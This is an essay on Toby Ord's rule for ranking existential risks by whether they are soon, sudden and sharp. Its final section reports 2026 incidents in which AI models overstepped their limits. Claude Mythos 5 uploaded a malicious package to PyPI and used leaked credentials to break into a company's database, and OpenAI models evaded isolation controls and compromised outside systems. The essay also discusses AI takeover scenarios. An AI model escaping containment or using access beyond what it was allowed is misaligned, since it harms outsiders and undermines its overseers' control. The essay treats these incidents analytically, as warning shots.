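# Toby Ord's "soon, sudden and sharp" rule for ranking existential risks

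## What does the rule say, and why does Ord give it?

An existential risk is a risk that something will permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious example, but an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever end would also count. Researchers have studied many candidates, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Time and money are limited, so anyone who wants to reduce the total danger has to decide which risks to work on first.

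In a table in chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives rough estimates of the chance that each of these dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
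| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total reflects his expectation that humanity will take the problem seriously, and he thinks it would roughly double under business as usual. Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on carbon emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the climate reacts to them, and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

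Ord sets priorities by asking where extra time or money would most reduce the total risk, so the table, with AI at the top and asteroids at the bottom, is not a list of priorities. The answer depends on three quantities that effective altruists (people who try to work out, with evidence, how to do the most good) commonly use to compare problems. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, which for an existential risk is roughly its share of the total risk. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives. An extra researcher may do more good working on a small risk with obvious work left undone than on a large one where they can make no progress.

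Ord adds a rule of thumb that, other things equal, people should give priority to risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". Because other things must be equal, the rule doesn't imply that a tiny risk this decade outranks a large one later in the century. It applies most clearly when risks are nearly tied, as with nuclear war and climate change, which have the same probability in the table but would unfold in very different ways.

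### Soon

A risk is "soon" if the catastrophe may happen early, assuming it happens at all. Ord's most basic reason for starting with such risks is that people can put off work on a distant danger, but not on a near one. For example, people in the 2070s can still work to prevent a catastrophe in the 2080s, but it will be too late for them to prevent one in the 2030s.

He also expects later risks to attract more resources before they arrive, as humanity grows more powerful and more people recognize its predicament. For example, suppose two risks are the same size, but one can strike only in ten years' time and the other only in sixty, and each receives the same fixed budget every year until its date. The earlier risk will get ten years of work in total, and the later one sixty. If every doubling of the total work removes about the same amount of risk, a little extra work does six times as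 much good on the earlier risk. The ratio is even higher if budgets grow over time, as Ord expects.

Ord's remaining reason is that people can see more clearly what to do about an imminent danger, whereas work on a distant one has "more chance of being misdirected". Someone in 1930 who wanted to prevent nuclear war would have had very little information to work from, since scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. A plan made then might have concentrated on the wrong science or the wrong countries.

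The first of these reasons has a gap, because a catastrophe can strike long after the last date on which people can easily prevent it. Carbon dioxide from this decade's power stations will still be warming the planet long after the stations have closed. An asteroid due in sixty years needs only a slight push if a spacecraft reaches it early, but a much harder one if the mission leaves late. In cases like these, "deal with it later" is bad advice because the deadline for useful work is close even though the harm is distant. Ord's reasoning therefore supports giving priority to risks whose deadline for action is close, and the date of the catastrophe is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for that deadline.

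The rule still leaves room for concern about the far future. Because distant events are so hard to predict, Ord recommends that people who want to help with them prioritize knowledge and capacity building over direct work. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of working notes on the chapter, highlights this advice. Such preparation remains useful even when today's guess about the danger turns out to be wrong.

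### Sudden

A sudden catastrophe unfolds fast once it is under way and leaves little time to react. A fast-spreading pandemic, for example, can catch the public and governments unprepared. Climate change is the standard example of a slow catastrophe, because its damage builds up over decades and gives them a chance to notice it, argue about it and change course.

The difference shows up in what a delay costs. If infections double every three days, a government that spends ten days agreeing on a response will face about ten times as many cases at the end of the argument as at the beginning. Ten days of argument about carbon emissions change almost nothing. (Ten *years* of it are another matter.)

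Whether a threat moves too fast to stop depends on how quickly people can respond. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, published the same year as Ord's book, makes this point about dangers that spread on their own. New technology may produce faster threats, but better technology and institutions also let people react faster. A virus that would have outrun any vaccine programme in 1990 might not outrun one today.

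Slow risks can still go unaddressed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for harm that a great many people cause together without knowing it, usually because the damage is indirect or delayed. People used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health, and they burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest that people may be bad at addressing problems that will not appear for generations. A slow risk therefore gives people time to respond only once they recognise it, and that time helps only if they use it. Ord's preference for prioritising sudden risks is safest when people have already noticed the slow risk being compared.

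### Sharp

Ord calls a risk sharp if smaller disasters of the same kind are unlikely to come before the catastrophe. A smaller disaster or a near miss is a warning shot, which shows people that a larger disaster is possible. "Sharp" therefore refers to the likely lack of warning shots, not to the severity of the catastrophe.

Severity would in any case have been a poor way to choose between risks. Every existential catastrophe, by definition, permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, so nearly all of them are about equally severe. Still, one might kill everyone in a week and another might leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, and people can reasonably disagree about which is worse. But when Ord estimates the importance of a risk, he usually sets such differences aside and looks at how much it adds to the total probability of existential catastrophe.

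Warning shots convince people who would have dismissed an argument about something that has never happened. They also show which precautions fail, and can create the political will to pay for better ones. In a later interview, Ord gave cars and guns as examples. He said people met weaker versions of both first, and learned from harms they could manage. Wiblin summarises the interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

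Covid-19 is a more recent, mixed case. In his 2024 update, Ord writes that the pandemic exposed weaknesses in global institutions and preparedness, and also spurred innovation in vaccines. The vaccine work leaves the world better protected against the next pandemic. But the weaknesses still have to be repaired, and a government whose plans failed can lose interest once the emergency has passed.

A warning shot can also go unnoticed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that blame gives people a reason to avoid risky activities, but often also a reason to hide risks. If a laboratory has a near miss with a dangerous pathogen and keeps quiet about it, other laboratories can't learn from it. A smaller disaster can also do too much damage to serve as a useful warning. In the same article, they describe how one global catastrophe might damage humanity's defences so badly that a second, soon afterwards,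 causes extinction when neither would have done so alone. Ord's case for treating sharp risks as more urgent therefore assumes that the warning shots for other risks are public, survivable and followed by enough time to act on them.

A catastrophe is sudden if it unfolds quickly, and sharp if no smaller events of its kind came before it as a warning. A large asteroid impact is about as sudden as a catastrophe can be, because it does global damage almost at once, with no small early stage at which anyone could step in. But it isn't sharp, because smaller impacts are far more common and show that the danger is real. In 2013, for example, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, broke windows for miles around and injured more than a thousand people. Natural pandemics are also sudden without being sharp, since history is full of smaller ones.

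A risk that is sharp but not sudden is rarer, but possible at least in theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider one route to extinction in which an environmental change pushes the average number of healthy children below the level needed to replace the population. Suppose a new pollutant did this everywhere, and no town or country had ever gone through a smaller version. The risk would be sharp, because there had been no warning shot. But it would not be at all sudden, because the population would take generations to dwindle, and scientists would have most of that time to look for the cause and a cure.

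Astronomers may spot an asteroid years before it arrives. The sighting is a warning in the everyday sense, and it makes that asteroid much easier to deal with, but it is not a warning shot, because nothing has yet gone wrong. Whether the risk is sharp depends on whether smaller disasters will come first, and we can't learn that from a sighting.

### How speed and lack of warning weaken humanity's defences

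Most harmful events come nowhere near causing extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this by three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from growing into a global catastrophe, on a scale that might threaten civilisation. Resilience is what lets some people survive even then, and eventually rebuild. A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the authors write its probability as a product:

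p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suddenness mainly affects *g*. For example, a danger with invented values of 10% for *c*, 20% for *g* and 5% for *e* has a 0.1% probability of causing extinction, or 1 in 1,000. If it moved so fast that no response was possible, *g* would rise to 100% and the probability of extinction would rise fivefold, to 1 in 200, even though *c* and *e* stayed the same.

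The article describes a few ways for this to happen. Some catastrophes, like the large asteroid, are already global when people first feel them. Others grow in one or two enormous steps, as when a handful of people at the top of a chain of command start a nuclear war, leaving very few chances to intervene. Epidemics grow through many smaller steps, which normally gives people more chances to act. They lose that advantage if the steps follow one another too quickly, or if the disease has a long incubation period and spreads widely before anyone recognises the danger.

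Sharpness mainly affects *c*. People make aircraft and power stations safer by studying accidents, but a sharp risk has no accidents to study. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think unforeseen harm is most plausible with unprecedented technologies, such as advanced AI, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. These technologies may also lack a record of smaller failures. If that lack doubled *c* in the example, from 10% to 20%, the risk would double again, to 1 in 100. Response would probably be worse too, since nobody would have tested the emergency plans in a real event.

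So far this shows only that sudden and sharp risks are likely to be bigger, which a good probability estimate should already reflect. The layers also explain why such risks might deserve effort *now*. Some of the useful work on a slow danger can wait until the damage is visible, when many people will want to help, but nearly all the work on a sudden one has to happen in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach this conclusion for asteroids. Because *g* is close to 100% and very hard to lower, they would spend nothing on stopping the damage from spreading after an impact, and would instead fund finding and deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. If the risk is also sharp, people have to do this early work without a smaller disaster to persuade them it is necessary.

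The article is a more reliable guide to how these properties do harm than to how much weight they deserve. It covers only extinction, not the other ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. A permanent tyranny might leave everyone alive, so resilience in the article's sense would not protect against it. The article also compares layers of defence against a given risk and takes no position on how to divide resources between risks, which is the choice Ord's rule is for.

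## How does the rule combine with scale, tractability and neglectedness?

If scale, tractability and neglectedness are each written as a ratio, they multiply to give the number Ord is after, the good that an extra unit of resources does. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (an online discussion site), gives the units:

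- Scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and receives $100 million a year, and each 1% increase in funding solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it solves 0.1% of the problem. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

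The formula combining scale, tractability and neglectedness doesn't include when a risk might strike, so a risk that might strike in ten years gets the same score as one that might strike in fifty if their probability, funding and tractability match. Ord's rule seems to supply this information, but how much it adds depends on how people measure the three factors.

### What "other things equal" holds fixed

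Ord's reasons for prioritizing risks that could come soon all concern neglectedness or tractability. Later risks are less neglected because there will be more time and resources to address them, and they are less tractable now because early work on them may be misdirected.

If two risks are equal in scale, in the tractability of work done today, and in the total resources they will receive before their deadlines, there is hardly any reason to prioritize the sooner one. A careful estimate of the later risk's probability already accounts for the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

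The rule is more useful if "other things" means the rough estimates people usually have, such as the risk's probability, this year's spending on it and how hard the problem is. Two risks can match on all of these and still differ greatly in how much work people will do on them in time to reduce them.

Suddenness and sharpness also affect neglectedness, because extra help may not arrive later for either kind of risk. A sharp risk may be more neglected than a similar risk with warning shots, but it may also be less tractable because there are no accidents to study. An extra dollar spent on the sharp risk could therefore do either more good or less.

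In the forum post *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, jackchang110 (2023) asked whether urgency should be added to scale, tractability and neglectedness, since people could still work on animal welfare in 500 years' time but AI safety can't wait. Another user, Pablo, replied that urgency is a heuristic for finding promising problems, not a fourth factor. The three factors already multiply to give the good done per extra dollar, so anyone who adds a fourth has to redefine one of the others to make the units cancel. Pablo saw no natural way to do this.

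Another participant thought the factors should be functions of time, and gave the example of a student who has a small quiz on Monday and a big exam on different material on Friday. The student may do best to study for the quiz first, because studying for it will be worthless by Tuesday and most of the exam revision can wait. The exam is more important throughout, but an hour spent on the quiz does more good at the start of the week.

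In a 2025 reply to *How to factor urgency when comparing problems?*, the user MichaelStJules treated urgency as part of neglectedness by counting the resources a problem will receive in the future as well as those it receives now.

These answers are compatible. Treating the factors as functions of time is the most general approach, but it requires forecasting every factor for every year. Adding up future spending is much easier and covers most of Ord's case for "soon", though not his point that people see near dangers more clearly. The rule can then serve as a heuristic for spotting risks where this year's spending is misleading.

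80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, scores neglectedness by current spending and staff in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It admits that it has no general way to allow for problems that may receive much more effort later, although it suggests considering where spending is heading.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two risks are equally likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and each receives $100 million this year, with funding growing by 5% a year. One can strike only in 10 years and the other only in 50. By their deadlines, the earlier risk will have received about $1.26 billion and the later one about $20.9 billion.

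Suppose also that each doubling of total spending cuts either risk by the same number of percentage points, *k*. Total spending of *X* then produces a reduction that grows with the logarithm of *X*, and the effect of one more dollar is:

k / (X × ln 2)

The effect of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total. If *k* is one percentage point, an extra $1 million reduces the earlier risk by about 0.0011 percentage points and the later one by about 0.00007. The extra money does about 17 times as much good on the earlier risk. If a doubling removes the same *fraction* of a large risk as of a small one, the later risk would need to be about 17 times as likely for the money to do equal good, so a 1% risk in ten years would match a 17% risk in fifty.

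The advantage depends heavily on how fast funding grows.

| Annual growth in funding | Total after 10 years | Total after 50 years | Advantage of the earlier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 5 times |
| 5% | $1.26 billion | $20.9 billion | 17 times |
| 10% | $1.59 billion | $116 billion | 73 times |

Sharpness can enter the same calculation. Suppose two risks both have a deadline in ten years, but one produces a warning shot after five years that multiplies its funding tenfold from then on. That risk will receive about $7.6 billion in total, while the sharp risk, which gives no warning, will receive $1.26 billion. If the two are equally tractable, an extra dollar does about six times as much good on the sharp risk.

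Adding a separate bonus for "soon" after counting future spending in this way would count the same advantage twice. For example, on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, every two points stand for a factor of ten, so the 17-fold advantage is worth about 2.4 points. Adding two more points for urgency would raise the advantage to about 170-fold. An adjustment for "soon" makes sense only if the neglectedness score uses this year's spending, which is the same for both risks.

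The result also depends on the assumption about doublings. The usual reason for this assumption is that nobody knows how much a solution will cost. Suppose it could cost anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, and each doubling of spending in that range seems equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Raising spending from $1 billion to $2 billion then has the same chance of success as raising it from $100 million to $200 million, but costs ten times as much.

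People who know more about a problem can do better than this. A comment on the 2022 essay gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing vaccines to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Extra money can also make no difference to a soon risk. If preventing the earlier catastrophe takes a $10 billion project and funding will reach only $1.26 billion, a small extra donation achieves nothing.

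The example also leaves out past work. If each risk had already received $5 billion, the earlier risk's advantage would fall from a factor of 17 to about 4.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, published a more careful version of this model. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years out. The value of an extra unit of work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is the product of three ratios:

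- how likely the early scenario is, compared with the late one
- how relevant work done now would be to each
- how much total work the late scenario will receive, compared with the early one

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. The median estimates of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the researchers thought the early scenario much less likely. But individual estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, work on the early scenario would be less than half as valuable at the lowest estimate and about ten times as valuable at the highest.

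In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% bigger today stays 1% bigger and the deadline has no effect. In the two-risk example, an extra $1 million this year would then add about $13 million to the earlier risk's eventual total and $209 million to the later one's. Both are increases of 1%, so both do the same good, and the 17-fold advantage disappears. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between his two models. I think this tendency of work to attract more work is the most serious limit on the example, because early work on a neglected risk often consists of persuading other people to join in.

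Future funding is also uncertain. Suppose the later risk's funding has a 50% chance of growing as expected and a 50% chance of stopping after ten years. If it stops, the later risk ends up with the same $1.26 billion as the earlier one, and an extra dollar does just as much good. Averaged over both cases, the earlier risk's advantage is only about 1.9 times. A comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay about which problems in AI strategy people can safely leave for later, makes the same point. If there is a 50% chance that others will later do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic, the value of working on it now falls by about half, and even a 90% chance leaves a tenth of the value.

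### Direct work or preparation first?

A high-priority risk doesn't always need direct work immediately. In an earlier paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which later.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on making AI safer and then learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

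This and the preference for soon risks both follow from the fact that work is easier to aim when the danger is close in time. People today should therefore favour risks that are near, and leave much of the direct work on distant ones to people who will live closer to them.

Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early. Course setting means checking whether the overall effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it if so. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, such as by taking a degree at the start of a career instead of the end. Growth means using today's labour or money to get more later. Ord suggested an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work. He thought it plausible that course setting or growth could be worth ten times as much now as later.

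Some direct work still has to start early because of serial depth, meaning one stage must finish before the next can begin. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He also saw a place for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the field respectable enough to attract other academics.

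Whether to prepare before starting work on a risk depends partly on how close the deadline is. Suppose a team has ten years, and spending one of them choosing the right approach would make all its later work 50% more effective. The remaining nine years would then be worth 13.5 years of work, so the year is well spent. If the team had only two years, it would get the equivalent of 1.5 years of work instead of two, so it should start at once. A risk can therefore be soon enough to deserve priority and still leave time for preparation.

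Donors face a similar choice between spending now and investing to spend later. Ord estimated that invested funds could buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A donor who cares about the later risk in the worked example could therefore invest for most of the 50 years and buy three to six times as much labour. That would cut the earlier risk's advantage from 17 times to between three and five times. In the book, Ord calls early action "higher leverage, but more easily wasted".

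### The missing weights

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks what to do if one risk scores higher on the three factors but another is sooner, more sudden or sharper. Ord gives no weights that would settle this. The notes find no major flaw in the rule itself, but raise the concern that people could use it to justify whatever they already believe.

In an imagined argument between two people, one puts AI first because it is the most likely existential risk and is sharp. The other puts nuclear war first because it is sooner and because humanity could survive a war but be more vulnerable to other dangers afterwards. Each can appeal to something in Ord's chapter, but nothing in it settles who is right.

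The critics also object that Ord barely estimates tractability, although he accepts that it matters. He relies instead on a principle of proportionality. If risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to how much each adds to the total risk. By his 2020 estimates, AI would get a hundred times as much as nuclear war.

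Ord credits the principle to Owen Cotton-Barratt and doesn't prove it, but it follows from the assumption about doublings. Suppose a risk has probability *p* and receives *X* dollars in total. If each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any risk, an extra dollar does good in proportion to *p*/*X*. The best division makes *p*/*X* equal for every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would do more good. *X* must therefore be proportional to *p*.

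Here *X* is the total a risk receives before its deadline, not its budget for one year. Two equally likely risks should end up with equal totals, so the one with less time needs a larger annual budget. On this reading, the principle of proportionality already includes much of the preference for soon risks. In the worked example, even if the world spent the whole first decade's money, about $2.5 billion, on the earlier risk, the later one would receive nearly $20 billion afterwards, so an extra dollar would still do about eight times as much good on the earlier risk. Few people would want to follow the model to this extreme, given how much the result depends on its assumptions about growth and returns.

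Equal tractability is another large assumption. The 2022 essay on tractability argues that most problems fall within a hundredfold range. Its baseline is a problem where one doubling of resources brings a 10% chance of success. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and the essay argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. This makes it more reasonable for Ord to leave tractability out when he has no information about it. But differences within a hundredfold range can still outweigh a 17-fold advantage from timing.

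The worked example answers part of the critics' complaint. "Soon" needs no separate weight if people estimate how much work each risk will receive before it arrives. The harm nuclear war does by worsening other dangers counts as part of its scale. The two people can then argue about their estimates of work and scale.

Suppose AI and nuclear war are equally tractable and equally well funded today, and nuclear war has the full 17-fold advantage from being sooner. Ord's estimates make AI a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so AI still ranks higher by a factor of about six. But his estimate for nuclear war covers only the direct risk. He thinks that war between great powers, counting the other dangers it makes worse, adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century. If nuclear war accounts for one point of that, AI's lead in scale shrinks to ten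 times, and nuclear war ranks slightly higher.

The answer therefore depends on a forecast of funding and a guess about indirect harm, and people can adjust either to get the answer they want. But a funding forecast is easier to check than a weight for "soon", because anyone can later compare it with actual budgets.

Nuclear war also fits the example badly because it could happen this year or in 2090. Much of the work that prevents it, such as keeping early-warning systems reliable, has to continue every year. Whether nuclear war is the sooner of the two risks depends on when dangerous AI arrives.

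## What does the rule imply for the priority of AI risk?

### Soon

Under Ord's rule, AI can count as a sooner risk than nuclear war, even though nuclear war could start tonight and AI that could end human control may still be decades away. "Soon" refers to when a catastrophe would come if it came at all. If the danger of nuclear war stays the same every year, only about 5% of the next century's nuclear risk falls in the next five years. The danger from AI depends mostly on when a certain level of AI arrives, and Ord gives about a 20% chance that it will arrive within five years.

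That figure comes from a March 2026 essay in which Ord argued for "broad timelines". AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He chose this threshold for transformative AI because it marks the deadline for much of the useful work, such as solving alignment or agreeing to pause. His forecast therefore suits the rule better than a forecast of the catastrophe itself, which might come later.

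Other forecasters disagree with him in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Part of the gap exists because they are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is also wide, running from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years.

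Ord's forecast puts half of the probability after 2038, so the claim that AI counts as soon is an inference from his rule and not simply his forecast. The doublings assumption from the worked example helps test this inference. It makes the value of an extra dollar in each scenario proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the total work done before the deadline. The table below simplifies Ord's forecast to three arrival dates and assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives and that the same amount of safety work happens every year.

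| AI arrives in | Chance | Share of an extra dollar's value, if no work has happened yet | Share, if ten years' worth of work has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 57% | 35% |
| 9 years | 30% | 29% | 36% |
| 30 years | 50% | 14% | 29% |

Early arrival gets more than its 20% share in both columns, which supports treating AI as a "soon" risk. But the later scenarios still account for 43% to 65% of the value, so it would be a mistake to ignore them.

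Ord similarly wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival, which means putting more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because it would catch people least prepared. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and started to bet on early arrival.

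Ord uses the example of writing a book to show what such a bet would give up. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the project keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. New research fields take even longer. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it.

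The 80% figure compares the book with the same book in a world without the deadline, not with other things the writer could do this year. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety has an extra advantage now because the field is more neglected than it will be later, and that this advantage can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

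Some people in the field would put more emphasis on preparing for early arrival than Ord does. They argue that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for long timelines often doesn't help if AI comes early. That seems right for a method of monitoring AI systems, which people can keep improving. It's less convincing for a political campaign that loses all its credibility when the date it predicted passes without incident.

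### Sudden

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and if this speeds up progress, dangerous abilities could arrive with little notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much of this work the company's agents can do. In October 2026 they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

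Completing 46% of such tasks doesn't mean that AI does 46% of the research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the work they keep may limit how fast a project goes. For example, if programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60% remains, so the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

Ord makes the same kind of argument in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published in August 2026. He thinks it is credible but unlikely that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same) will cause an explosion in abilities. Part of research is working out which changes to try, and he saw little evidence that AI could do that. Even if AI could replace every human researcher, progress might level off as the systems became harder to improve. He recorded the interview in July, and AI has improved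 quickly since then, so his doubts about its research abilities may be out of date.

A smaller speed-up could still be dangerous. Ord cites a rule of thumb from his colleague Tom Davidson, in which AI makes about five years' worth of progress in one year and then slows down. Ord calls the five years guesswork, but he expects self-improvement to speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on alignment or governance. People would then be less prepared for each new level of ability than at the normal pace. A misaligned system might also pass its aims on to the successors it helped build.

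All of this concerns the speed of AI progress, whereas "sudden" in Ord's rule refers to the speed of the catastrophe. Abilities could improve slowly for thirty years until one widely used system seized control in a week. They could also leap ahead in a single year, after which people gradually lost control over decades. Ord suggests one reason for such a delay when he compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who has enormous potential but no experience of running a company. He thinks reaching a senior level could take between six months and twenty years, depending on the job.

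In *The Precipice*, Ord focuses on an AI system seizing control of the future, because he finds this the most plausible existential risk from AI. Such a takeover would probably be sudden, since a slow one would give people time to switch the system off. But he also mentions a gradual scenario, in which people hand over more and more power to AI and inhuman values come to shape the future.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, this dependence weakens, and so does people's bargaining power. Losses in one area also worsen losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth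 to lobby for laws that favour automation, and voters would have less economic power to resist. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, and each step may look sensible to those who take it.

The argument is theoretical, and governments could interrupt the process, for example by sharing out the income from AI or reserving some decisions for people. But if the argument is right, part of AI risk isn't sudden, and the rule gives that part lower priority. That priority should be only slightly lower, because people may lose the power to reverse the process long before most of the harm appears.

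### Sharp

AI risk is sharp if smaller AI disasters are unlikely to come first. Several incidents in 2026 looked like candidates for such smaller disasters. In an assessment published that September, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

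In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic reran it from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, but these made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

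The problem went beyond one faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

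These incidents did limited damage and are warning shots for one kind of AI danger, in which a capable system escapes its limits and harms outsiders while pursuing a task. They are weaker warnings of a deliberate takeover, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards that protect its released products.

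They also show how easily people can miss a warning. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had overlooked the relevant records. A much wider search of about 481 million records then found no other case as serious. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

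A warning lowers a risk's priority under the rule only if people act on the warning. The sharp risk's sixfold advantage in the earlier example came from a warning shot that multiplied the other risk's funding by ten. If the warning had raised funding by only 50%, the advantage would have been about 1.3-fold.

OpenAI did act in 2026, pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability, so the pause can't be attributed to the incident alone.

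*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Later that month the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

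Anthropic added tests based on the incidents, tightened its monitoring and set stricter requirements for outside testing partners. When it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is still a lot, though the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

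Most of these changes are voluntary, and a company can reverse them when a competitor pulls ahead. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In its policy proposals, the company asks governments for stronger security requirements and supports slowing frontier AI development, but it also calls for giving advanced AI to people who defend computer systems. A warning about AI can therefore lead to more use of AI as well as more caution.

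Ord already had doubts about warning shots in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he suggested that the public and regulators might stop paying attention after enough examples of AI misbehaving when little was at stake. The response in 2026 is some evidence against this, at least for the companies involved, but it doesn't show how they would react after many such incidents.

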